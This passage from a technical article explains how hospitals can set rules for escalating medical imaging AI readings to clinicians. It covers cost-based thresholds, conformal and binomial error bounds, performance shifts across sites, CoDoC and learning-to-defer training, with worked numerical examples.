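The most serious failure in the three-site test was a drop in sensitivity, the share of true cases a model labels "present", and it was unrelated to the heatmaps. Chapagai and colleagues had set the threshold for each finding on NIH radiographs. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, and it identified only one of the 121 radiographs with oedema. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136. The transformer identified no oedema.

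The convolutional network could still tell Stanford radiographs with oedema from those without it, scoring the one with oedema higher in 83% of random pairs. But nearly all the scores fell below the NIH threshold. Sensitivity rose for other findings, including atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), where the transformer's went from 0.495 to 0.700.

A misplaced threshold also makes the escalation rule less reliable, because the margin is the distance between the score and that threshold. If a patient with oedema scores far below the threshold, the reading looks like a confident "absent", and a rule based on the margin would accept it. Labelled cases from the new hospital can correct this, and Chapagai and colleagues recommend using them for thresholds and confidence scores before any heatmap check.

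## Setting the escalation threshold

A confidence score only ranks cases, so someone has to choose the cut-off between accepting the AI's reading and escalating it. They can base that choice on the harm errors cause and the resources clinician readings require, on how many readings clinicians have time for, or on the highest error rate the hospital will tolerate.

### Weighing a reading against an error

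Suppose a model gives a patient a calibrated probability *p* of having a disease. Missing the disease costs C_FN, a false alarm costs C_FP and a clinician's reading costs C_R. If the clinician never makes a mistake, the expected costs are:

- *p* · C_FN if the hospital accepts a reading of "absent"
- (1 − *p*) · C_FP if it accepts a reading of "present"
- C_R if it escalates the case

In this example, a missed disease is as bad as 100 clinician readings and a false positive is as bad as 5, so C_FN = 100, C_FP = 5 and C_R = 1. For a patient with a 3% probability of disease (*p* = 0.03), the expected loss is 3 if the AI reports "absent", 4.85 if it reports "present" and 1 if a clinician reads the image, so a clinician should read it. With these values, a reading has a lower expected loss than "absent" when 100*p* > 1, or *p* is above 1%, and a lower expected loss than "present" when 5(1 − *p*)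 > 1, or *p* is below 80%. A clinician should therefore read the image when *p* is between 1% and 80%.

Cases are worth escalating only within a band of *p*, because one of the two labels has a low expected cost near each end of the scale, but neither does in between. The software's expected cost is highest at *p* = 4.8%, where it is 4.76 for both labels. If a clinician's reading cost more than that, no case would be worth escalating.

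C. K. Chow published the original version of this rule in 1970, for errors that all carry the same penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses the rule as a band. If a clinician's reading carries *c* times the penalty of an error, the rule escalates when *c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the band runs from 20% to 80%. If errors carry unequal penalties, the band is not centered on 50%.

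### A clinician who also makes mistakes

Real clinicians miss diseases and raise false alarms, so escalation costs more than the reading itself. If the clinician has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp (the share of healthy patients the clinician clears), the expected cost is

C_R + *p*(1 − Se) · C_FN + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp) · C_FP

Setting this equal to the cost of each automatic label gives the two ends of the band:

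*p*_low = [C_R + (1 − Sp) · C_FP] / [Se · C_FN + (1 − Sp) · C_FP]

*p*_high = [Sp · C_FP − C_R] / [Sp · C_FP + (1 − Se) · C_FN]

For a clinician with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, *p*_low is 1.25/90.25, or about 1.4%, and *p*_high is 3.75/14.75, or about 25%. The lower end is almost unchanged, but the upper end has dropped from 80% to about 25%.

This happens because the clinician misses some cases. Of 100 patients with *p* = 50%, 50 have the disease. Escalating all 100 costs about 613, of which 500 comes from the 5 cases the clinician misses and the rest from readings and false alarms. Accepting "present" for all 100 produces 50 false alarms and costs 250.

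That calculation assumes a clinician who ignores the AI output and is equally accurate on every image. A radiologist who knows that the model gave 50% would probably overlook fewer of these diseases. The upper end also no longer applies if the hospital accepts only "absent" readings and escalates the rest.

Doctors' readings of ultrasound images suggest that a department can escalate too many cases. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues used 66 doctors' assessments of ovarian tumours from 20 centres. About 14 doctors assessed each examination, and a tissue diagnosis served as the reference. The researchers ran the AI first and referred the cases with the least certain predictions. As more cases went to doctors, results improved and then got worse. On images from hospitals and devices included in the models' training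 data, the best share to refer was 5% for one model and 40% for another. These percentages are rough because the test set had only 278 patients.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) states that escalation raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the escalated cases. The paper's model identifies days when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon, and it was right on 93% of the days it escalated. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. But accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so a hospital might accept a small drop in accuracy in exchange for fewer misses.

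### Two thresholds on a calibrated scale

With the example costs and a perfect clinician, accepting "absent" requires 99% confidence, but accepting "present" requires only 80%. No single cut-off on the maximum probability can meet both requirements. A cut-off of 0.99 sends clinicians every "present" with confidence between 80% and 99%, although a reading in that range costs more than it saves. A cut-off of 0.80 accepts "absent" for a patient with *p* = 19%, which has an expected cost of 19, compared with 1 for a reading.

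Thresholds derived from costs also need calibrated probabilities. Recalibration usually preserves the ranking of cases, but it changes which cases fall inside a fixed band. Suppose a network's logits are twice as large as they should be. An output of 1% then corresponds to a true risk of 9.1%, and an output of 80% to a true risk of 66.7%. A hospital that applies the 1%–80% band to these outputs would accept "absent" for patients whose risk is as high as 9%.

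The probabilities have to be accurate only near the two ends of the band. If the upper threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Accuracy near the lower end is hard to check. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 1%, the expected number with the disease is 10, but chance alone could easily make it 4 or 17.

The river study had this problem. A risk estimate built from six kinds of signal ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But the rule based on it had a loss of 0.567 per day and sent 44% of days to a reviewer, compared with 0.416 and 31% for Chow's rule. Yu and colleagues had weighted a miss 100 times as heavily as a review, so the estimate had to be accurate near a risk of 1%, and they had only 1,195 past days to fit it on, about 98 of them errors.

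### A fixed number of readings

The band may contain more patients than clinicians have time for. Yu and colleagues show that the cheapest policy for a fixed number of readings is to rank patients by expected saving, which is the cost of the automatic label minus the cost of escalating. The table uses the example costs and gives each patient the cheaper of the two labels:

| *p* | Automatic label | Its expected cost | Saving, perfect clinician | Saving, clinician with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity |
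|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | absent | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 3% | absent | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| 5% | present | 4.75 | 3.75 | 3.01 |
| 30% | present | 3.50 | 2.50 | −0.68 |
| 50% | present | 2.50 | 1.50 | −3.63 |
| 90% | present | 0.50 | −0.50 | −9.53 |

Ranking by entropy would put the patient at 50% first. Even with a perfect clinician, reading that image saves less than half as much as reading the one at 5%.

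A shortage of readers has the same effect as a higher C_R. If a perfect clinician has time only for patients whose reading saves more than 2, the band shrinks from 1%–80% to 3%–40%, just as it would if C_R were 3. Each further reading saves less than the one before, so an extra radiologist helps most in a department far short of capacity.

The number of cases clinicians can review changes from day to day. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue that a fixed penalty per escalation can't account for experts who work different shifts and take days off. Their system receives each expert's capacity only when it assigns a batch of cases, then looks for the assignment with the lowest total penalty for errors. In tests on bank fraud with nine simulated analysts, it reduced that penalty by 8.4% on average. A drawback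 of daily quotas in a hospital is that a clinician may read the scan of a patient with a 2% risk on Tuesday but not on an understaffed Saturday.

The threshold should also account for waiting time, which rises steeply as readers approach capacity. Suppose one radiologist reads an average of 10 escalated images an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and reading times, an image waits an average of 24 minutes if 8 arrive per hour, 54 minutes if 9 arrive and 114 minutes if 9.5 arrive. A slightly lower threshold can therefore delay every patient in the queue by escalating more images.

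Researchers have studied such queues mainly for triage software. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), from the FDA, found that reordering the worklist saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. But moving flagged patients up can delay others. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models several devices working on one queue and warns that an analysis of only the patients they target can overlook these delays. To model its own queue, a hospital needs the inputs listed in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025): disease prevalence, the time between arrivals, the number of radiologists, their reading times and the software's error rates.

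### Conformal risk control

Many hospitals would find it easier to name a tolerable error rate than to put a price on a missed cancer. Conformal risk control turns such a rate, *α*, into a threshold. Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *RetinaGuard*, applied it to photographs of the retina:

1. They froze the model and a risk score that estimates the chance that its reading is wrong.
2. They set aside *n* = 384 labelled images that had played no part in training.
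3. For each possible cut-off, the software counts *k*, the number of these images that the rule would accept even though the AI had misread them.
4. It chooses the highest cut-off at which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*. With *α* = 5%, *k* can be at most 18.
5. The rule accepts a new image if its risk score is no higher than the cut-off.

The added 1 in the numerator treats the new patient as a wrongly accepted case, which is the worst possibility.

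The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new patient and the calibration patients were equally likely to have arrived in any order. For example, suppose the calibration set has 99 patients with cancer, and the hospital accepts "absent" only for scores below the lowest of theirs. If a new patient with cancer is exchangeable with those 99, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of accepting "absent" for the new patient is 1 in 100. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the hospital can then accept far fewer cases.

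Conformal risk control bounds the share of all patients whose reading is wrong but accepted. This share is lower than the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted readings. With the weaker of its two models, RetinaGuard accepted 37.0% of images at a target of 5%. If wrongly accepted images reach 5% of all images, they make up 13.5% of the accepted ones. Conformal risk control can't bound selective risk directly because it requires a quantity that never falls as the cut-off loosens, and selective risk falls whenever the next accepted reading is correct.

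A shared target is still a fair way to compare rules. At the same 5% target, the confidence rule, which escalates the least confident cases, allowed only 10.3% coverage. When each rule had to escalate 20% of the images, RetinaGuard caught 119 of the 280 unsafe readings and the confidence rule caught 88. RetinaGuard's advantage shrank to a few percentage points with the stronger model.

### Several findings on one image

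A guarantee for each finding can still leave a heavy workload and many errors per patient. In *CRC-Router*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied conformal risk control separately to 14 findings on NIH chest X-rays, with a target of 5% for each. The rule accepted 91.3% of the readings on average, and wrongly accepted readings fell from 9.2% to 3.9%. All findings except pneumothorax (5.9%) met the target on the test images.

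One escalated finding sends the whole radiograph to a clinician. If escalations were independent across the 14 findings, at most 0.913¹⁴, or 28%, of radiographs would be fully accepted, and at least 72% would go to a clinician. Clustering of escalations on difficult images would lower the share sent to a clinician, but not below about 12%, because the rule almost never escalated four of the findings and accepted the other ten about 88% of the time on average.

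Errors also add up across findings. An average error rate of 3.9% over 14 findings comes to 0.55 wrong accepted labels per radiograph, although some of these may be mistakes in the NIH labels. For a rare finding, a model can meet the target without escalating any cases. If 2% of patients have the finding and the model never reports it, the error rate is 2%.

Sulman and colleagues avoid both problems by defining one error for the whole image. A reading is unsafe if the model wrongly classifies the image as normal or abnormal, or misses any disease that is present. False alarms for individual diseases don't count, since they lead to a review. By this stricter definition, even the better model's readings were unsafe on 229 of 640 test images, which helps explain why the rule could accept so few.

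### Exact binomial bounds

Conformal risk control keeps the error rate below the target on average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. A hospital with an unlucky sample can exceed it. An exact binomial bound, also called a Clopper-Pearson bound, gives a stated confidence for the sample actually drawn, and it can bound selective risk:

1. The developer fixes a list of candidate cut-offs before looking at the calibration labels.
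2. For each cut-off, the software counts the accepted calibration cases, *m*, and the errors among them, *k*.
3. It finds the error rate *U* at which *k* or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

   Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*m*, *i*) *U*ⁱ (1 − *U*)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

4. Among the cut-offs with *U* below the target, it chooses the one that accepts the most cases.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *U*)ᵐ = 0.05. For *m* = 299, *U* is just under 1%, so 299 accepted cases without an error are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Reaching the same conclusion takes 473 cases if there is one error and 628 if there are two.

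Trying many cut-offs weakens the guarantee, because an unsafe one may pass by luck. In the ShiftGuard experiment, Gogulapati tried 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size, so he divided the allowed 5% chance of passing an unsafe cut-off by 315. At that stricter level, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 871 accepted cases without an error, instead of 299. With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, using entropy as the score gave 85% coverage, and 2.05% of the accepted test predictions were wrong. With 250 images, two of the five scores couldn't meet the target at any cut-off.

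Testing the cut-offs in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure removes the need to correct for multiple tests. An unsafe cut-off can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

### Conformal triage of head CT scans

In a February 2024 preprint, *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues used binomial bounds to set both ends of a band. The underlying model, from Massachusetts General Hospital, was designed to detect brain haemorrhage on CT, but it also responded to tumours and other serious abnormalities. It scores each slice of the scan, and a second step combines the scores into one probability for the examination.

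Examinations above an upper threshold form a high-risk group, those below a lower threshold form a low-risk group, and the rest are uncertain. The upper threshold should guarantee a minimum positive predictive value, the share of the high-risk group that has an abnormality. The lower one should do the same for negative predictive value, the share of the low-risk group that is free of abnormalities. The method needs only labelled examinations from the hospital that will use it, with no retraining.

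The team had 9,122 consecutive examinations with labels that software had extracted from the radiology reports and a neuroradiologist had checked. They set the thresholds on 3,000 of these and tested them on the rest, and also on 827 examinations that a neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience had labelled from the scans. The table gives the results for three ways of combining the slice scores, with a target of 95% for both predictive values:

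| Labels | Combination method | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From reports | Isotonic regression | 94.2% | 93.3% | 3.4% |
| From reports | Logistic regression | 94.7% | 100% | 8.3% |
| From reports | Simple threshold | 96.3% | 100% | 22.5% |
| From the expert | Isotonic regression | 87.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| From the expert | Logistic regression | 89.3% | 100% | 13.9% |
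| From the expert | Simple threshold | 94.2% | 100% | 28.9% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues report in their abstract that false positives fell from 233 to 8, with 14% of examinations left uncertain. The 14% matches the result for logistic regression on the expert's labels. With that method, nearly 11% of the low-risk group had an abnormality, more than twice the 5% that the target allowed, and isotonic regression did even worse.

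Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the calibration labels. Radiologists had overlooked some abnormalities when they wrote the original reports, so during calibration the low-risk group seemed to contain fewer abnormalities than it actually did. No statistical bound can correct for this, because an error is counted only if the label shows it.

For comparison, a rule written by hand by the neuroradiologist classed an examination as positive if at least three slices scored 0.9 or more, negative if no more than one slice scored above 0.6, and uncertain otherwise. On the expert's labels, its negative predictive value was 94%, as good as the best calibrated version, with 17% of examinations uncertain. Its weakness was the high-risk group, where the positive predictive value fell from 92% on the expert's labels to 70% on labels from reports.

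### Bounding missed cancers

A high negative predictive value means little when a disease is rare. If 6 in 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer, software that calls every mammogram normal is right 99.4% of the time. Its selective risk of 0.6% is within a 1% limit, although it misses every cancer. It also has a 17% chance of making no errors on 299 mammograms, because that is the chance that none of the women has cancer.

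The hospital needs to bound the share of cancers that the rule accepts as normal, so only cancers count towards the sample. To show with 95% confidence that this share is no more than 1%, the hospital needs 299 cancers, and the rule must escalate or report all of them. At 6 cancers per 1,000 screening examinations, that takes about 50,000 examinations. If the rule accepts one cancer as normal, the hospital needs 473 cancers, or about 79,000 examinations, to show the same thing.

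These are minimum figures, and a good rule can easily fail the test. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half of what the limit allows, the chance of seeing no misses among 299 cancers is only 22%. Verifying a looser limit of 5% takes only 59 cancers without a miss, from about 10,000 examinations. Conformal risk control needs only 99 cancers for a 1% limit, but it guarantees that limit only on average, not for the particular sample the hospital used.

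Hospitals can reach these numbers faster by pooling cancers from several years or sites. The guarantee then holds for future cancers only if the pooled ones resemble them in size, type and image quality.

### Subgroups and new hospitals

The average error rate can meet its target even when the rate for one group of patients is high. If a rule accepts AI readings for 900 patients in one group, with 18 errors, and 100 in another, with 12 errors, the overall selective risk is 3%, but it is 2% in the larger group and 12% in the smaller one.

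Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, calculate how weak a guarantee on the overall error rate can be for a small group. If a method is wrong for at most a share *α* of all patients, and the group makes up a share *π* of them, the method could be wrong for as much as *α*/*π* of the group. If *α* is 1% and cancer is present in 0.6% of screens, *α*/*π* exceeds 1, so the method could miss every cancer without breaking the guarantee.

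The test included 123 patients with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. For each patient, the method lists the outcomes it can't rule out, and the list should include the true one 90% of the time. The rule releases a patient without review if survival is the only outcome on the list. With one threshold for everybody, the lists included the true outcome for 91% of all patients but only 61% of those who died, and the rule released the other 39% of them without review.

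Separate thresholds for each outcome cut that figure to 1.7%, but sent 96% of all patients to review. The calibration sample of 31 patients contained about seven deaths on average, but a separate threshold at this level needs at least nine. With fewer, the method can't rule out death for any patient, so it sends them all to review.

A hospital can also calibrate separately by scanner, age group or breast density if it knows the group before anyone reads the image. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) meets this condition because its groups are image regions derived from the outline the model draws. But each group needs its own data. Showing a 1% limit on missed cancers in each of four density groups takes 299 cancers per group, and finding that many in the rarest group takes far more screening examinations.

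Every guarantee described here holds only while new patients resemble the calibration sample. The NIH thresholds that missed nearly every case of oedema at Stanford carried no guarantee, but the same shift could have invalidated a conformal threshold's guarantee. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on data from familiar hospitals may not suit a new one, and their models needed more help from doctors on images from unfamiliar hospitals and devices.

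Yu and colleagues tested a cautious fallback that treats any case far from the training data as having at least a 50% chance of error. On ten other rivers, it flagged every day for review. Assuming the reviewer made no mistakes, this policy had the lowest cost of those they compared on eight of the ten rivers, where the model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. For a hospital with a new product, the equivalent is to have clinicians read every image until the hospital has enough labelled cases of its own to set a threshold.

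## Rules learned from clinicians' past readings

The thresholds in the previous section assume that a clinician is equally accurate on every image. Radiologists find some images harder than others, and the AI may also make more errors on those images. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on two groups of 100 radiographs and gets 70 right in each. Radiologists get 90 right in the first group and 65 in the second. Escalating the first group removes 20 errors, but escalating the second adds 5 and uses up 100 readings. The model's confidence is the same for both groups, so a rule needs information about the clinicians to treat the groups differently.

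Which clinician reads the case also matters. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, counted how often the reader was right when a reader and an AI disagreed about a mammogram. Consultants were right in 145 of 319 disagreements (45%) and junior residents in 278 of 838 (33%). About 70% of the disagreements concerned women with cancer, which suggests the test set had a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, so the percentages would differ in practice.

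### How CoDoC finds its score bands

CoDoC, the Google research system that typically escalates scores in the middle of the range, learns its cut-offs from clinicians' past opinions. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, described the method in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of it in July 2023. It works as follows:

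1. The developer runs the finished diagnostic model on past cases that it did not train on. The model itself stays unchanged.
2. For each case, the developer records the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome, for example from a biopsy.
3. For each part of the score range, the software estimates how sensitivity and specificity would change if the clinician's opinion replaced the model's label.
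4. It combines the two changes into one number, the advantage of escalating. The rule escalates wherever the advantage is positive.
5. For a new patient, the rule needs only the model's score.

If sensitivity has a weight of *λ* and specificity a weight of 1 − *λ*, the advantage at a score *z* below the model's threshold is

*A*(*z*) = *λ* · P(*z*, clinician finds it | disease) − (1 − *λ*) · P(*z*, clinician raises a false alarm | no disease)

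Above the threshold, where the model reports the disease as present, it is

*A*(*z*) = (1 − *λ*) · P(*z*, clinician clears the patient | no disease) − *λ* · P(*z*, clinician misses it | disease)

The table applies this to invented records of 100 women with cancer and 1,000 without, using equal weights and a threshold of 0.5. The last two numerical columns give the change, in percentage points, if the clinician reads the whole band.

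| Score | AI label | Cancers (found by clinician) | Healthy women (cleared by clinician) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | absent | 5 (1) | 700 (672) | +1.0 | −2.8 | accept |
| 0.2–0.5 | absent | 15 (9) | 200 (180) | +9.0 | −2.0 | escalate |
| 0.5–0.8 | present | 20 (16) | 80 (60) | −4.0 | +6.0 | escalate |
| 0.8–1 | present | 60 (51) | 20 (12) | −9.0 | +1.2 | accept |

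The model alone has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the clinician alone has 77% and 92.4%. The rule reaches 85% and 94% while referring only 315 of the 1,100 women to the clinician. It does not refer women in the lowest band, where five cancers are missed, because the clinician would find only one of them and raise 28 false alarms.

Real records contain few cancers, so many cut-offs may do equally well on them. If no past cancer scored between 0.18 and 0.23, for example, the records can't show where in that gap the sensitivity would change. CoDoC therefore smooths the data with kernel density estimation, which replaces each case with a small bump and adds the bumps into a curve. The cut-offs are the scores where the smoothed advantage crosses zero. Dvijotham and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing on separate cases. Smoothing performed almost the same as a direct search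 for thresholds on large collections, but better on a small US collection.

### CoDoC's results on past records

The largest breast screening test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two centres in England. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the rule on 12,169 other cases, including 243 cancers, and chose among versions of it using about 48,600 more. British screening uses double reading, and a third reader may settle a disagreement between the first two.

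| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

When escalated cases received double reading and the rule was set to favour specificity, readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7, a cut of 66%. The abstract also reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, but the specificities in the table imply a drop of about 21%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women.

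The paper's wording understates the trade-offs in the other versions. The version set for higher sensitivity found more cancers but raised false alarms among healthy women by about a quarter. Dvijotham and colleagues still classed its specificity as non-inferior because their test allowed a drop of five percentage points, which would more than double the false alarms in this setting. They also describe CoDoC with one reader as more accurate than double reading, with 15% of one reader's workload, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, equivalent to missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

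A second test used a different AI on mammograms from NYU Langone Health. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer readings. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by more than three points.

The team also tested the AI from the British test at a US community screening centre whose data had not been used to train it, and fitted a new rule on cases from that centre. The AI's accuracy fell, but the combined system found 56.9% of the cancers, while the radiologists found 50.0%. The difference is about 12 of the 174 cancers, and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 13.2 percentage points. Dvijotham and colleagues report that the rule still improved on both the AI and the clinicians when tuned on only 40 local cases.

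CoDoC did not always help. In Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had both a chest radiograph and a sputum test for tuberculosis. The researchers had results from five commercial AI products and used half of the cases to fit a rule for each product. Adding radiologists improved specificity for three products, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. It did not help the other two, which were already far better than the radiologists. To see whether any rule based on the score could help these two, the team allowed up to ten separate escalation bands and fitted them on the test cases, which favours the rule. Even so, they found almost no improvement. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it buys an escalation system.

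The rule works without information about why clinicians do better in a score band. On the British mammograms, it escalated more women over 70, for whom the AI had a much lower specificity than the reader, although it was not given their ages. It also improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose opinions were not used to fit it. All of these results reuse opinions that clinicians gave in ordinary work, so they depend on the assumption that clinicians would read the escalated images equally well if they saw no others.

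### Training the model and the rule together

CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, so a hospital can add it to a product it isn't allowed to modify. A developer who controls the model can instead train the model and the escalation rule together, an approach called learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced the standard training objective for this approach.

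The network gets one extra output, "escalate", which shares the softmax with its labels. For a past case with the true label *y* and the clinician's label *m*, the loss is

loss = −ln *p*(*y*) − *I* · ln *p*(escalate)

where *I* is 1 if *m* = *y* and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the correct label. The second rewards escalation, but only in cases where the clinician was right.

Suppose the network gives "present" 0.5, "absent" 0.2 and "escalate" 0.3 for three past radiographs:

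| Case | True label | Clinician | Loss | Effect of training on "escalate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | present | −ln 0.5 − ln 0.3 = 1.90 | raises it |
| 2 | present | absent | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 | lowers it |
| 3 | absent | absent | −ln 0.2 − ln 0.3 = 2.81 | raises it |

In case 2 the clinician was wrong, so the network can lower the loss only by moving probability from the other two outputs to "present". Case 3 has the highest loss because the network favoured the wrong label and also gave little weight to a clinician who was right.

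Over many similar images, these effects balance. If the true label is "present" for 70% of them and the clinician is right on 80%, the loss is lowest when the outputs are 0.39 for "present", 0.17 for "absent" and 0.44 for "escalate". "Escalate" has the highest output, so the case goes to the clinician. If the images are just as hard for the AI but the clinician is right on only 60%, the best outputs are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the AI's reading of "present" is kept.

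Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the ideal rule as

escalate if P(clinician is right | image) ≥ maxₖ P(label *k* | image)

When the model and the clinician are equally likely to be right, the rule sends the image to the clinician. It therefore escalates every image in a group that both always read correctly, although this prevents no errors. To reduce the number of clinician readings, the developer has to add a penalty for each escalation.

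Mozannar and Sontag proved that their 2020 loss is consistent, meaning that the best possible function under the loss makes the same decisions as the ideal rule. But real networks can't represent every function, and later work found that minimising this loss may fail to find a combination that makes no errors, even when a limited family of models contains one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) describe this problem in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* and develop losses to fix it.

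CoDoC and learning to defer both need clinicians' readings of the training cases, but not of a new patient's image when routing it. They therefore avoid the circularity of signals that depend on an expert's outline. But the readings must be separate from the true labels. If a developer extracts the labels from radiology reports and uses the same reports as the clinicians' readings, the clinician appears to be right every time, and the loss above would train the network to escalate everything.

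### Too few readings

Archives often lack separate readings by clinicians, so a common workaround is to give escalation a fixed penalty, which treats clinicians as equally accurate on every image. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) does this with an ensemble of 50 networks. A second, small network receives the 50 outputs and two measures of entropy, then outputs either a label or a decision to escalate.

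They tested it on detecting pleural effusion in 17,102 chest radiographs. It reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.96 on accepted cases while escalating 36% of patients. Learning to defer without the ensemble's uncertainty had to escalate 69% to reach the same score. The gain came from predicting the AI's errors better, since the method had no information about where clinicians make theirs.

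Other researchers fill in the missing readings. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) train a model on one clinician's existing readings, use it to predict that clinician's missing ones, and train the escalation rule on both. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, object that a hospital would need to train and maintain a separate model for every clinician.

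Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) treat the missing readings as hidden variables, so training uses the probabilities of the answers a clinician might have given. In a loss like the one above, a missing reading with a 70% chance of being right would count as 0.7 of a correct reading. Their method also controls how the workload is divided among clinicians. According to Ramgolam and colleagues, it handles inconsistent readings by using more data, but it can't adapt to a clinician who wasn't in the training data.

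Their own method adapts to a new clinician from a few examples, each consisting of an image, its true label and the clinician's label. One network uses these examples to produce a description of the clinician's strengths, and another uses that description to predict whether the clinician would label a further image correctly. These predictions supply the missing training data. When a new clinician joins, the system produces a description from their past readings and adjusts its escalations without retraining.

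Ramgolam and colleagues tested this with ten simulated experts on small photographs of objects, images of clothing and images of traffic signs. On the object photographs, each expert was always right on eight of ten categories and always wrong on the other two. With 100 readings per expert, more than 99% of the readings were missing. Half of the experts in this test were new to the system. Its two main versions were right on about 89% of the photographs, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and about 82% for the experts alone.

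Radiologists are much harder to learn from. Fifty readings by a radiologist who is wrong 5% of the time contain two or three errors, which is too few to show a pattern. The method also needs experts who are consistently right or wrong on similar images, but a radiologist may find one small nodule and overlook the next. The benefit depends on strong experts. When the simulated experts knew only two of the ten categories, every version of the method did worse than the classifier alone.

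### Predicting when a radiologist will disagree

Hospitals that already use an AI aid also have records of which AI findings the radiologist kept in the report. In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) studied these records for DrAid, a chest radiograph aid used at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam. Their final sample had 9,775 patients. The AI and the final report disagreed on 6.5% of labels on average, although the rates listed for individual findings average 5.3%. The rate was 1.2% for pneumothorax and 15% for lung scars.

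They propose a model that predicts, for each finding, whether the radiologist will disagree with the AI. The screen then sorts the findings into four groups:

- If the model predicts disagreement on an urgent finding, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report.
- If it predicts disagreement on a less urgent finding, the finding appears in a list for quick access.
- If it predicts agreement that a finding is present, the software adds the finding to the report, and the radiologist can remove it.
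- If it predicts agreement that a finding is absent, the finding stays off the screen unless the radiologist searches for it.

A radiologist still opens every image, so the system directs attention within a reading but doesn't reduce the number of readings. It can also request a second opinion if it rates an AI prediction on an urgent finding as trustworthy and the radiologist rejects that prediction.

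Sanchez and colleagues estimated from a simulation that the design would cut the radiologists' burden by 4.8%, even with second opinions on 5% of disagreements over urgent findings. They chose how much effort the simulation assigned to each click, search and look at the image. By default, the simulated disagreement model flags 80% of disagreements and 3% of agreements. At a disagreement rate of 6.5%, it would correctly flag 52 disagreements per 1,000 labels, miss 13 and falsely flag 28 agreements. Sanchez and colleagues say that the balance between safety and workload depends on reducing the false flags.

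These records are also a weak guide to the AI's errors. The radiologist saw the AI's findings before writing the report and may have accepted some wrong ones as a result. A model trained on such reports would then predict agreement on the errors that most need a second look. One radiologist also read more than 99% of the sample, so the model would mostly learn that person's habits.

### Clinicians whose accuracy changes

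A rule learned from past readings assumes that clinicians stay as accurate as they were. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. With the example costs from the previous section and a sensitivity of 90%, that drop would narrow the range of probabilities at which a case is worth escalating from about 2.1%–22% to 2.6%–19%.

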